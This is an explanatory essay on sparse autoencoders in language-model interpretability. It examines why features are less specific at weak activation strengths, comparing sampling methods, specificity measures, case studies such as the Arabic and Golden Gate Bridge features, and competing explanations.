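# Why the features of sparse autoencoders are harder to interpret when they activate weakly, and what setting weak activations to zero achieves

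## Sparse autoencoder features and their activation strengths

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept, such as text in Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge, or a bug in a piece of code. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call SAEs the most widely adopted framework for breaking the internals of language models into interpretable units in *DECODE*.

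At every token (a word or a fragment of one), each feature has an activation, a number that is zero when the feature is off and positive when it is on. Near the top of a feature's range, the size of this number mostly reflects the strength of the concept in the text, but near the bottom it often does not. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) write in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* that many sparse autoencoder features are only interpretable at high activation strengths. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) list monitoring a network for the activation of a particular feature among several proposed uses of features. Anyone who does this must decide how to treat weak activations, and one option is to set them to zero.

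### Concepts as directions

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. At each layer, the model's state at that token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues deliberately used a tiny model with one middle layer of 512 units, or neurons, so each activation vector has 512 entries and is a point in a 512-dimensional space.

Most neurons do not stand for a single concept. One neuron in the small model, for example, responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. A concept more plausibly corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons, some raised and some lowered. The strength of the concept is then how far the activation vector extends along that direction. The direction that Bricken and colleagues found for Arabic script has coefficients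 of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and its three largest coefficients are all negative. When they searched for neurons with Arabic script among their 20 strongest examples, they found only one neuron, with one such example, so someone who looked only at neurons would have missed the concept.

Representing concepts as directions also lets a model store more concepts than it has neurons. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition means using such nearly orthogonal directions to store more features than there are dimensions. It can work because concepts are sparse. Text is rarely Arabic, a DNA sequence and a software licence at once, so few directions are in use at any moment and they seldom interfere with one another.

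When feature directions are not exactly perpendicular, an active feature produces a spurious signal along the directions of other features, called interference. For example, two concepts might have directions of length one with a dot product of 0.1, which makes the directions nearly perpendicular. If the second concept is present at strength 10 and the first is absent, a measurement along the first direction still gives 1. When several other concepts are present, their contributions can add up or cancel.

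All this is still a hypothesis about how networks work. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are fundamentally made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, but they became more confident after their experiments that some version of superposition is true.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list. An SAE does this with two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector and computes an activation for each feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, slightly simplified, the encoder is

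$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_i\big)$$

and the decoder is

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector, with $n$ entries, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. There are $m$ features. Feature $i$ has activation $f_i(x)$, encoder weight vector $w_i$ and a scalar encoder bias $b_i$. The unit vector $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant vector that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its input, the expression in the outer brackets, is the feature's pre-activation.

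Training adjusts all the weights, biases and directions to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x) \Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ stands for the average over the activation vectors in the training data. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 penalty, a charge on the sum of all feature activations, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavy the charge is. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild each vector from a great many features at once, and there would be little reason to expect any of them to mean something. (In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, directions may have any length, and the penalty multiplies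 each activation by the length of its direction. Otherwise training could shrink the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long directions.)

The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most has 4,096 features for 512 neurons, and the largest one in *Scaling Monosemanticity* has about 34 million. Nobody chooses in advance which concepts the features will represent. People or language models name each feature afterwards by looking at text on which it is active.

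These formulas don't distinguish a feature that is clearly on from one that is barely on. Suppose a feature has a bias of −2. If the weighted sum $w_i \cdot (x - b_{\mathrm{dec}})$ is 7, the activation is 5; if it is 1.9, the activation is 0; and if it is 2.1, the activation is 0.1. The ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero and lets every positive one through, however small. The L1 penalty discourages activations in proportion to their size, so an activation of 0.1 adds only a fiftieth as much to the loss as an activation of 5.

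A weighted sum of 2.1 can also come about in several ways. The concept may be faintly present, a related concept may be strongly present, or a dozen unrelated directions may each contribute a little. The encoder has only one set of weights and one bias per feature to tell these cases apart on every token. Bricken and colleagues describe it as a linear approximation to more powerful sparse coding methods, which work out the active features of each vector in several steps. Training partly compensates by tilting the encoder weights of features with similar directions further apart than the directions themselves, which reduces the crosstalk between them. In a replication that appeared alongside the paper, the outside researcher Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder weights and its direction (1 would mean that the two point the same way).

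### Measuring a feature and a dictionary

Checking whether a feature means what its name suggests requires a test for the concept that does not depend on the SAE. Arabic script is easy to test for because its characters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard numbering of written characters. Bricken and colleagues used these blocks to score every token by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in their data as a whole. The test is imperfect because it treats punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts as non-Arabic.

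Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. (Statisticians call these precision and recall; in medical testing, "specificity" means something else.) In the data of Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Suppose a text of one million tokens has these proportions and the feature is active on 1,000 of them. Then 810 of those 1,000 tokens are Arabic, so the specificity is 81%. The whole text contains 1,300 Arabic tokens, so the sensitivity is 810 out of 1,300, or about 62%.

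The 62% depends on the invented figure of 1,000, but the real feature does miss some Arabic text. In five of the random examples that Bricken and colleagues looked at, it is inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a second Arabic feature is active in exactly those places. The SAE as a whole may therefore capture what one feature misses. Specificity is a better indicator of polysemanticity than sensitivity, because a unit that responds to unrelated things will have low specificity. It is also the figure that changes with activation strength. The 81% is an average over values from 25%, where the feature is barely active, to 98%, where its activation is above 5.

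The remaining measures describe a whole SAE rather than a single feature. L0 is the average number of features active per token. If the SAE reconstructs an Arabic token from the script feature and 39 others, that token contributes 40 to the average, however weakly the 39 activate. The reconstruction error, which is also part of the loss, is the portion of the model's activations at that token that those 40 features don't account for. The three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

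Downstream loss measures how much the missing part matters to the model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) defines it as the language model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. In the Arabic case, one would run the model up to the chosen layer, replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, let the model finish, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. Bricken and colleagues use a scale where 0% means the loss rises as much as it would if the layer were wiped out, and 100% means it doesn't rise at all. Their main SAE recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

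Good scores on these last three measures do not show that the features are interpretable. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE that uses one feature per token. It could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a feature for each, but nobody would learn anything from such an SAE.

### Two ways of sampling activations

A common feature may be active on many thousands of tokens, so people judge it from a sample, and the choice of sample matters a good deal. The easiest method is to look only at the strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues considered this a weakness of their own earlier work, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until one examines their weaker activations.

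To remedy this, they divided the range from zero to the feature's maximum into 11 evenly spaced intervals and drew equally from each. Quantile sampling instead ranks all the tokens on which the feature is active by activation strength, cuts the ranking into groups of equal size, and draws from each group. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tested their interpretations on ten examples from each of ten such groups (deciles). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses quartiles of the nonzero activations and adds up to ten of the strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues describe Bricken and colleagues as sampling from "quantiles", but Bricken and colleagues used evenly spaced intervals.

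The two methods would agree if activations were spread evenly over the range, but most of a feature's firings are usually weak, with a long thin tail of strong ones. Consider an invented feature with a maximum activation of 10 and 1,000 firings, of which 700 are below 1. The concept is present in 30% of those 700 and in 95% of the rest, at every strength. With ten even intervals, weak firings make up a tenth of the sample, and the specificity across the sample is about 89%. With deciles, they make up seven tenths, and the specificity is about 50%. The decile figure describes how often the concept would be present in a firing picked at random. Even intervals are better suited to studying what an activation of a given strength means.

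How lopsided the spread of activation strengths is differs from feature to feature. If a share $p$ of the Arabic feature's firings are barely active, with a specificity of 25%, its overall specificity cannot exceed $1 - 0.75p$, even if every other firing is on Arabic text. The overall specificity is 81%, so $p$ is at most about a quarter. Firings that are weak in a looser sense may still be the majority. Bricken and colleagues also say they picked this feature because it was easy to analyse.

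The choice of examples also affects how a feature is interpreted. Paulo and colleagues had a language model write interpretations from different samples of a feature's activations. Interpretations based on the strongest examples were concise and specific but did not cover the whole range of activations. When the examples came from all ten deciles of activation strength, the interpretations could be too broad to capture anything meaningful.

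### The competing explanations

Templeton and colleagues observed that features from Claude 3 Sonnet were less specific when they activated more weakly. They offer five possible reasons why weak activations are harder to interpret, but do not choose between them.

- The model may use the strength of an activation to represent its confidence that the concept is present.
- A feature may activate strongly on central examples of its concept and weakly on related ones, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature appears to do on other San Francisco landmarks.
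- The dictionary, meaning the SAE's learned set of features, may be imperfect, for instance because the architecture cannot separate one feature from another cleanly enough.
- Interference between directions that are not exactly orthogonal may make it hard for the model itself to activate its features on precisely the right examples.
- The name that people have given the feature may be slightly wrong, in a way that shows up more clearly at low activations.

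## How specificity changes with activation strength

All five explanations assume that features become less specific as they activate more weakly. How true this is depends on the feature and on how one judges the text. Specificity declines steeply for an Arabic feature and mildly for an apostrophe feature. It also seems to decline for a DNA feature, but most of that feature's apparent errors were errors in the test.

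### Scripts, DNA and apostrophes

The specificity of the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found rises from 25% for its weakest activations to 98% for activations above 5. Even the weakest activations occur on Arabic about 190 times as often as chance would predict. A weak activation multiplies the odds that the token is Arabic by about 250, and an activation above 5 multiplies them by about 38,000. Weak activations therefore carry information, but Arabic is so rare that three out of four of them are still on something else.

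Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activation correlates at 0.74 with the Arabic test. Some of the mismatch comes from Arabic text that the feature misses. Arabic characters often take two tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the second, while another feature fires on the first.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point, trained an SAE on it, and looked for the feature that best matched the Arabic one. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91 and agreed most on text that was clearly Arabic. But the second feature was more specific than the first when its activation was between 0 and 1. So how steeply specificity declines as activation weakens depends not only on the concept but also on something in the model or the SAE that can differ between training runs.

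Much like the Arabic feature, the Hebrew feature in the first model is highly specific when it activates strongly, but when it activates weakly it also fires on other text, especially other languages with their own Unicode characters. Some of its strong activations also fail the Hebrew test, but many of these seem to be on spaces and punctuation, which Hebrew shares with other scripts.

The DNA feature, which responds to long strings of the letters A, T, C and G, shows that a feature can look less specific at low activations because the test is too strict. The test accepts only those four letters and looks at groups of at least two tokens, because a single token such as CAT could be an English word. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. At lower activations, the feature often fired where the test found no DNA, which looks like the same decline as in the Arabic feature.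 Bricken and colleagues then read random examples at several activation levels. In all but two of the cases where the feature and the test disagreed, the text was a DNA sequence that the test had missed, for instance because a space separated two triplets of letters.

One of these disagreements is a matter of definition. The feature also fires on characters that introduce a DNA sequence, such as the "5'-" in "5'-TCT". A strict test counts this as an error because those characters are not themselves DNA, but switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed.

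A test can also be too loose, counting some wrong text as right, and this can hide a decline in specificity. Bricken and colleagues looked at examples from every activation level of their feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and judged it to be quite specific. The feature's correlation with their automatic test was only 0.38, mainly, they believe, because the test also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have a feature of their own. Their judgment therefore depends more on reading examples than on the test.

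*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a milder decline. For one feature, the researchers counted which tokens it was active on in each range of activation strengths. Most were apostrophes, particularly in the higher ranges. This method needs no separate test for the concept, but it only works for features that are active on a small set of tokens. It may also overstate how specific those features are. The feature is not active on every apostrophe, and two other features respond to apostrophes in particular contexts, such as "we'll" or "don't". If the first feature also stands for apostrophes in some particular context, its weak activations on apostrophes in other contexts are errors, but they are counted as correct.

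### Scoring intervals by hand

It would be hard to write a simple test for most features, such as one for text about fantasy games. Bricken and colleagues therefore relied on human judgement to find out how a typical feature behaves. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored a sample of features and neurons blind. The sample left out 168 of the 4,096 features because they were not active on any of 100 million examples, and another 292 because they were active on fewer than one example in a million.

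Jermyn scored each of the evenly spaced activation intervals separately against his overall hypothesis about the feature. The score reflected how confident he was in the hypothesis, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the feature and the tokens it made more likely. The authors considered a score above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this very subjective. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even form a hypothesis about it.

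Activations in higher intervals fitted the hypotheses better than those in lower ones. This is the study's best evidence that specificity declines at weaker activations in more than a few chosen features, but it is coarse. Jermyn scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons, an average of about 2.5 of the 11 intervals for each. That is too few to trace the decline in any single feature, so the result is a trend across the whole sample. Because the intervals are evenly spaced, most weak activations also fall into the lowest one or two, so the scores cannot distinguish the weakest activations from other weak ones.

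The interval scores also depend on the annotator's interpretation of the feature, because they measure how well the activations in each interval agree with it. Suppose a feature activates strongly on legal contracts and weakly on other formal writing. An annotator who interprets the feature as "contracts" will give the low intervals low scores, but one who interprets it as "formal writing" will not. A low score may therefore result from a poor choice of interpretation.

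Bricken and colleagues also automated part of this work by having the language model Claude write an explanation of each feature from examples, then use the explanation to predict the feature's activation on new text. Claude made 540 predictions per feature. Half of the text examples came from across the feature's activation range, whereas an earlier version of the method had used only the feature's strongest examples and random text. Since a sparse feature is off on nearly all random text, the earlier version mainly tested whether an explanation could be used to distinguish strong activations from zero, and a feature could score well even if its weak activations made no sense. Even with the wider sample, Claude predicted the activations of features much better than those of neurons. Still, Bricken and colleagues allowed that there may be some undetected polysemanticity in the low activations.

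### A rubric for abstract concepts

No list of characters can show whether a passage is about neuroscience. For their work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues therefore asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to read the text on which a feature was active and rate how well it matched the feature's description. The scale had four levels:

- 0: the feature is completely irrelevant to the text.
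- 1: the feature is only vaguely related to the text, or related to a part that is not near the highlighted words.
- 2: the feature is loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text close to them.
- 3: the feature cleanly identifies the highlighted words.

They did this for about 1,000 activations of each of four features, which stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. They chose features with straightforward meanings because these can be rated more reliably. They also checked a number of the ratings by hand. The strong activations all matched the descriptions well, and the ratings fell as the activations got weaker.

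A rating on this scale can fall from 3 to 2 because the text has moved to a neighbouring subject, or to 0 because the text has nothing to do with the feature. The Arabic figures have no intermediate ratings, because a token is either Arabic or not. Some weak activations are on text that is related to the feature's concept but does not match it exactly. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates weakly on related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. The brain sciences feature is active on books and courses about neuroscience, but also on psychology, cognitive science and related philosophy.

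The transit feature is harder to judge. It activates strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, and weakly on text such as mechanical instructions for which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues give this as an example of how weak activations often keep some connection to the core concept, and a through-hole does let one thing pass through another. But a reader who looks for such connections will often find them. It is hard to tell from one example whether the feature generalises from transit to passages of all kinds or merely responds to wording that the two subjects share.

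The ratings also depend on the description the rater uses. If the bridge feature were described as "famous sights, above all the Golden Gate Bridge", its weak activations on other monuments would get higher ratings, and the decline would look milder even though the feature was the same. We also can't tell from these four features how steep the decline is for most others. Templeton and colleagues did apply the rubric to randomly chosen features and found them more specific than neurons in the preceding layer, but they compared features as a whole rather than weak activations in particular.

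### The median firing

The ratings show that strong activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are about the bridge, but not that most of its activations are. This is the main objection in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post by a researcher who had worked on SAEs with another team. From the feature's published graph, the post concludes that the median activation falls in the range rated "irrelevant" under the rubric. It compares the feature's name to calling water "the drowning liquid", because on this reading the name fits only very high activations, which make up less than 10% of the total.

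The 10% is a rough estimate made by eye from a graph, but the objection does not depend on the exact figure. As long as most activations are weak and the weakest are mostly irrelevant to the feature's label, the label can fit the strongest activations while a typical one is about something else, or about nothing recognisable. This is compatible with the remark by Templeton and colleagues that weak activations often keep some specificity. The bridge feature's weak activations may well include some for other monuments, even if most are for something else.

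Templeton and colleagues were not too concerned about the low specificity scores of very weak activations, because they did not expect these activations to be especially meaningful. They wrote that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour and are highly specific.

The claim that large activations matter most is well supported in the one-layer model, where a feature adds to the model's output scores roughly in proportion to its activation. In models with more layers, later layers can transform the signal in ways that are not proportional. Bricken and colleagues say that the claim then rests on conjectures and heuristic arguments, such as the argument that models have many direct paths along which signals add up. Large activations plausibly matter most in Claude 3 Sonnet too, which has more than one layer, but the specificity ratings don't measure that.

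If the goal is to measure a feature's impact, it makes sense to weight each firing by its activation. Bricken and colleagues did this for the Arabic feature and found that most of the total activation came from Arabic text. A commenter on the blog post suggested nearly the same calculation for the bridge feature, dividing the sum of its activations on text about the bridge by the sum of all its activations.

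The two ways of counting can give very different answers. Take the invented feature from the previous section, which fires 1,000 times. The concept is present in 30% of the 700 weak firings and 95% of the 300 others. Suppose that the weak firings have an average activation of 0.3 and the others an average of 4, and that within each group strength has nothing to do with whether the concept is present. The weak firings then add up to 210 and the others to 1,200. If every firing counts equally, the specificity is about 50%. If firings count in proportion to their activation, it is

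$$\frac{0.30 \times 210 + 0.95 \times 1200}{210 + 1200} \approx 85\%.$$

Both figures describe the feature correctly. The second is more useful for describing what the feature contributes to the SAE's reconstruction. The first is more useful for interpreting an activation when one knows only that the feature is active, as when someone uses the feature as an alarm that ignores activation strength.

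Weak activations still matter to the model, even after weighting. In the example, they supply 15% of the total activation. The same commenter pointed out that removing them harms the model's predictions, though less than removing strong activations does, and that the model may be using weak activations in computations nobody has interpreted yet. If so, someone who understands a feature only from its strongest activations would misread what it does in those computations.

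Most experiments on the model's behaviour concern strong activations, so they provide little evidence about what a feature does when it is barely on. To show that the bridge and transit features affect what the model writes, Templeton and colleagues set them to ten times and five times their respective maximums. Bricken and colleagues set their Arabic feature to its highest observed value. They also removed it from text on which it was naturally active, and found that it had been helping the model to predict Arabic script, but the two groups of examples they describe are from the top of the feature's range and from about half that strength.

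The blog post's author suggested printing, next to each group of examples, the share of all firings it represents. A reader shown ten examples from an interval would then know whether that interval contains half of the feature's firings or 0.4% of them. The author also suggested searching a body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation on every match. This would measure sensitivity and show whether plain mentions of the bridge ever produce only a weak activation. Templeton and colleagues ran a small check of this kind on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages. The feature fired strongly in every language they showed, and on average it was more active on the sentence than any other feature. This is encouraging, but the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article about the bridge is about as central an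 example as one could find.

### Scoring by quantile, with and without an interpretation

Sampling by quantile partly answers the objection, because each group then represents an equal share of the firings. Paulo and colleagues drew their test examples from deciles of activation strength and used detection scoring, in which a language model receives an interpretation of a feature and a mixture of examples, then predicts which examples activate the feature. With deciles, one can compare how often the model recognises the weakest tenth of the firings with how often it recognises the strongest tenth.

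A poor result in the weakest tenth may mean either that the weak activations have nothing in common or that the interpretation leaves out what they share. Paulo and colleagues encountered the second problem with interpretations based only on the strongest examples.

Intruder detection, which Paulo and Belrose used in 2025, tests a feature without using an interpretation of it. A judge sees several examples that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to identify the one that doesn't. With five examples in total, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If the active examples all come from the weakest decile and judges still succeed well over 20% of the time, the weak activations have something recognisable in common, even if the feature's name doesn't describe it. A bad name can't explain results no better than guessing, because the judges never saw one.

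## The view that weak activations carry meaning

A feature that activates weakly on text without its concept may be working properly. The strength of the activation might represent how likely the concept is to be present, or how closely the text resembles a central example of it. Or the feature may track something broader than its label, in which case the weak examples are a better guide to what it does than the strong ones.

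### Strength as confidence

A language model has to predict the next token from incomplete information about the text. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models (2024)* describes this with hidden concepts that are each either true or false of a text. The words so far settle some of these concepts, and the model has to learn how likely the others are to be true given the settled ones. So even if a concept is either true or false, a number in between is useful for representing its probability, and a feature's activation could be that number.

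A weak firing on the wrong text would then express a low probability that the concept is present. Forecasts that give a 25% chance of rain are well calibrated if it rains on about 25 of every hundred days they cover. Similarly, a feature is calibrated if, among all its firings at a given strength, the concept is present as often as that strength implies. The Arabic feature's specificity of 25% when it is barely active is therefore well calibrated if that level of activation represents a 25% chance of Arabic in the model.

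The figure is low largely because Arabic is rare. If half of all text were Arabic, a weak activation would multiply the odds of Arabic by 250 and raise its probability from 50% to 99.6%.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect probabilities of this kind inside a language model, which *I Predict Therefore I Am (2025)* sets out. Suppose that hidden concepts $c$ generate the text, and that the next token $y$ depends on the preceding text $x$ only through them. Bayes' rule then gives, for any value of $c$,

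$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid c) + \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x, y).$$

A language model computes the left-hand side, up to a normalising constant, as the dot product of a vector for the text and a vector for the token. The first term on the right does not depend on the text, so the text affects the prediction only through the other two terms. The second term is the log probability of the concepts given the text. A model that predicts well should therefore represent something close to these probabilities in its final activation vector.

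Turning this argument into a theorem requires further assumptions. For example, *Concept Component Analysis (2026)* assumes, for a result of the same type, that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about which concepts apply. This fits poorly with the confidence view, which is about tokens where the text does leave uncertainty. The assumption only has to hold on average across texts, so it allows for occasional doubt, but the theory is best supported where there is the least uncertainty. The theory also describes the whole activation vector, and an SAE need not represent each concept's probability with a separate feature.

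*The Confidence Manifold (2026)* searched the 24,576 features of an SAE trained on the small language model GPT-2 for any that track whether the model's answer is correct. No single feature explained as much as 6% of the variance, while linear probes, which are directions trained for this purpose, explained over 35%. I would not put much weight on this result here, because confidence that an answer is correct is different from confidence that a text is Arabic. The SAE also came from layer 6, while the probes worked best at layer 11.

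A more serious problem is that the confidence view can appear to fit any detector. Whenever specificity rises with activation strength, we can assign each strength a probability after the fact that makes the feature perfectly calibrated. The view adds something to this only if it includes the claim that the uncertainty comes from the text the model has processed. Mistaken weak activations should then occur on tokens where the text so far is ambiguous, and become rarer once later words resolve the ambiguity. A weak activation that is correct a quarter of the time should also shift the model's predictions by about as much as a one-in-four chance warrants.

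A model can be uncertain whether a letter is Arabic, even though a human reader would not be, because it often receives only half a letter at a time. In the usual encoding of text as bytes, the second half of an Arabic letter can be identical to the second half of a Hebrew or Cyrillic one, so the model needs the first half to tell them apart. A small model may do this imperfectly. That would explain why the Hebrew feature activates weakly on other languages with their own Unicode characters, although overlapping directions could produce the same pattern.

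### Strength as closeness

The Golden Gate Bridge feature appears to activate weakly on passages about other San Francisco landmarks, even when they are clearly not about the bridge. Doubt does not explain this so well. The strength of the activation may instead reflect how close the text is to a central example. If so, people who have never seen the activations should be able to predict their order from strongest to weakest: the bridge, then similar bridges and nearby landmarks, then monuments elsewhere, then other subjects.

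This view has some support in how researchers think about directions. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah proposes that a representation is linear if features combine by addition and making a feature more intense corresponds to scaling its vector up. If a vector $v$ represents mild sarcasm, $2v$ represents stronger sarcasm, and the positive multiples of $v$ form a ray from zero. A weak activation would then be meaningful, because it would represent a small amount of the same thing.

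However, Olah's proposal distinguishes the intensity of a concept from closeness to it. Moving along a ray changes the intensity but keeps the meaning fixed, and the meaning changes only when the angle does. Another landmark therefore lies in a different direction, presumably one close to the Golden Gate Bridge's, rather than at a low intensity along the bridge's own ray.

The encoder of an SAE turns both kinds of difference into a single number. Suppose the bridge feature's encoder weights have length one and point exactly along the bridge's direction, and its bias is −2. A passing allusion to the bridge, with an intensity of 5, produces an activation of 5 − 2 = 3. A passage entirely about another landmark, with an intensity of 10 and a direction 60 degrees away, also produces an activation of 3, since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5 and 10 × 0.5 − 2 = 3. Both activations are meaningful,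 but this feature alone isn't enough to tell them apart without seeing which other features are active.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds (2025)* uses SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features to reconstruct data that lie on a circle, as data for a concept such as the day of the week might. Each feature covers one arc. A feature in a standard SAE responds most to points in line with its encoder weights, so it should be strongest near the middle of its arc and weaker towards the ends. Olah's example of a continuous concept is a model that places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. A Tuesday feature that was weakly active on that phrase would correctly indicate that the phrase is close to Tuesday.

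Real SAEs contain something similar. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins (2026)* finds five features for coffee in a single SAE. All five respond somewhat to coffee-related terms, but each responds more strongly to a narrower set of them. Larger SAEs often divide a topic in this way. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest SAE and eleven in their largest. Each of these related features will activate weakly on text that strongly activates the others, and an annotator with a narrow label in mind will count that as a mistake.

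The paper's title illustrates the problem with this view, since coffee and coffins have little in common besides their first four letters. If similar spelling counts as closeness, and so does a loose analogy such as the one between transit and through-holes, then closeness can explain almost any weak activation. A defender can reply by choosing the measure of similarity before looking at the activations. The coffee features do show some ordering by similarity, since the strongest response goes with the right region. But closeness in meaning does not explain weak activations on text that a careful rater finds wholly irrelevant, and the bridge feature seems to have many of those.

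SAEs whose activations can only be zero or one offer a way to test whether the size of an activation matters once a feature is on. Quirke and colleagues trained such SAEs. If strength encodes intensity or closeness, this restriction should lose information, and the reconstruction error did increase. The features scored as more interpretable, which suggests that people could not have interpreted much of the lost information. But the binary SAEs also had more features that were active extremely often and that nobody could interpret. After an adjustment for how often features are active, ordinary SAEs scored slightly better. I think this mildly supports the view that strength carries something useful, but it doesn't support any particular account of what that is.

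### A name that is too narrow

People usually name a feature after looking at its strongest examples. If those examples are all of one kind, the name will cover only that kind, and the feature's other examples will look like errors. The weak activations would then show where the name is wrong. On this view, a better name should improve the scores for weak activations without lowering them for strong ones.

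Explanations of features are known to be often wrong. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with automatically written explanations, describes one feature as concerning web development instructions. According to *SAEExplainer (2026)*, new text written to fit that explanation did not activate the feature, while text about the Dart programming language activated it strongly. The website describes another feature as third-person singular verbs, but the word "Hates" in film titles was what activated it. *SAEVerbalizer (2026)* reports a feature explained as "lasting, enduring, eternal states" that always activates most strongly on the word "forever".

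These errors do not support the argument, though, because each name is too broad or simply mistaken, rather than too narrow. A name that is too broad makes a feature look insensitive, because the feature does not activate on much of the text that fits the name. It cannot make weak activations look unspecific, because everything the feature activates on still fits the name. Only a name that leaves out some of what the feature responds to can do that. Paulo and colleagues provide better evidence of such names. They found that explanations based on the strongest examples do not cover the whole range of activations.

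A feature's name can also be too broad and too narrow at the same time. In the same July 2024 update, three researchers at Anthropic measured how often features from *Scaling Monosemanticity* were active when their concept was present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of text, each 128 tokens long, for their relevance to each concept. The features were mostly inactive on the relevant snippets. For example, the brain sciences feature did not fire anywhere in a passage about the regrowth of axons in the central nervous system, although Claude had given that passage the highest possible rating. The tourist attractions feature did not fire on a passage about Angkor Wat.

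The brain sciences feature does fire on psychology and related philosophy, so the label "brain sciences" leaves out some of what activates it. The label also covers a good deal that does not activate the feature. "The academic study of the mind" might fit both facts better, though that is only a guess. The researchers found another feature that tends to fire near the word "brain", often where the first one does not. They suggest that several features may together represent a broad topic, but they could not account for all the clear instances of a topic in this way.

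Anyone can keep widening a feature's name, from "contracts" to "formal writing" to "written English", until it fits every activation and is useless. A new name should therefore have to predict what makes the feature fire. *SAEExplainer* had new text written from each explanation and measured whether the feature fired on it, a test that a vague name will usually fail. *SAGE (2025)* proposes several explanations for a feature, tests them against the SAE and revises them over several rounds. This is partly because some features respond to several distinct patterns, which an explanation written in one pass tends to miss. If the best explanation that survives such testing is a list of unrelated things, the feature is mixed rather than poorly named.

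### How a correct feature can look mixed

There is an argument that some features would look mixed at low strengths even if the SAE had learned them perfectly and people had read every example with care. It applies most clearly to a one-layer model such as the one that Bricken and colleagues studied. There, a feature with activation $a$ adds $a$ times a fixed list of numbers to the model's output scores. (A normalisation step before the output makes this only approximately true.) If $\ell_j$ is the feature's effect on the score of token $j$ and $r_j$ is the score from everything else, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is

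$$\frac{P(j)}{P(k)} = \exp\big(a(\ell_j - \ell_k) + (r_j - r_k)\big).$$

If everything else stays the same, a stronger activation can only move this ratio in one direction, so it cannot first make token $j$ more likely than $k$ and then less likely.

This is no obstacle for a concept that is simply present or absent, because the feature needs only one "on" value, and a suitable list of effects will give the right fixed ratios. But some quantities need a ratio that rises and then falls. Suppose many stories make the hour of the day clear and then continue "Outside it was", followed by "light" or "dark". The odds of "light" should rise through the morning and fall through the afternoon, and a single feature whose activation follows the hour cannot produce this pattern.

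Two features can together produce roughly the pattern the stories call for. Suppose the first feature's activation equals the number of hours since midnight, and each unit adds 1 to the log odds of "light". The second feature is off until noon and then grows by 2 every hour, and each unit subtracts 1. If everything else contributes −6, the log odds are −6 at midnight, 0 at six in the morning, 6 at noon, 0 at six in the evening and −6 again at the next midnight.

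The second feature is accurately described as "hours since noon", but that description makes sense only to someone who knows about the first feature and what the two do together. An annotator would probably name it "night", because its strongest examples, with activations near 24, are all from late at night, and it makes the word "dark" more likely. If night begins at six in the evening, that name is wrong whenever the activation is below 12. At one in the afternoon, for example, the activation is 2. The error is in the name, since the SAE's feature and the model's use of it are both correct.

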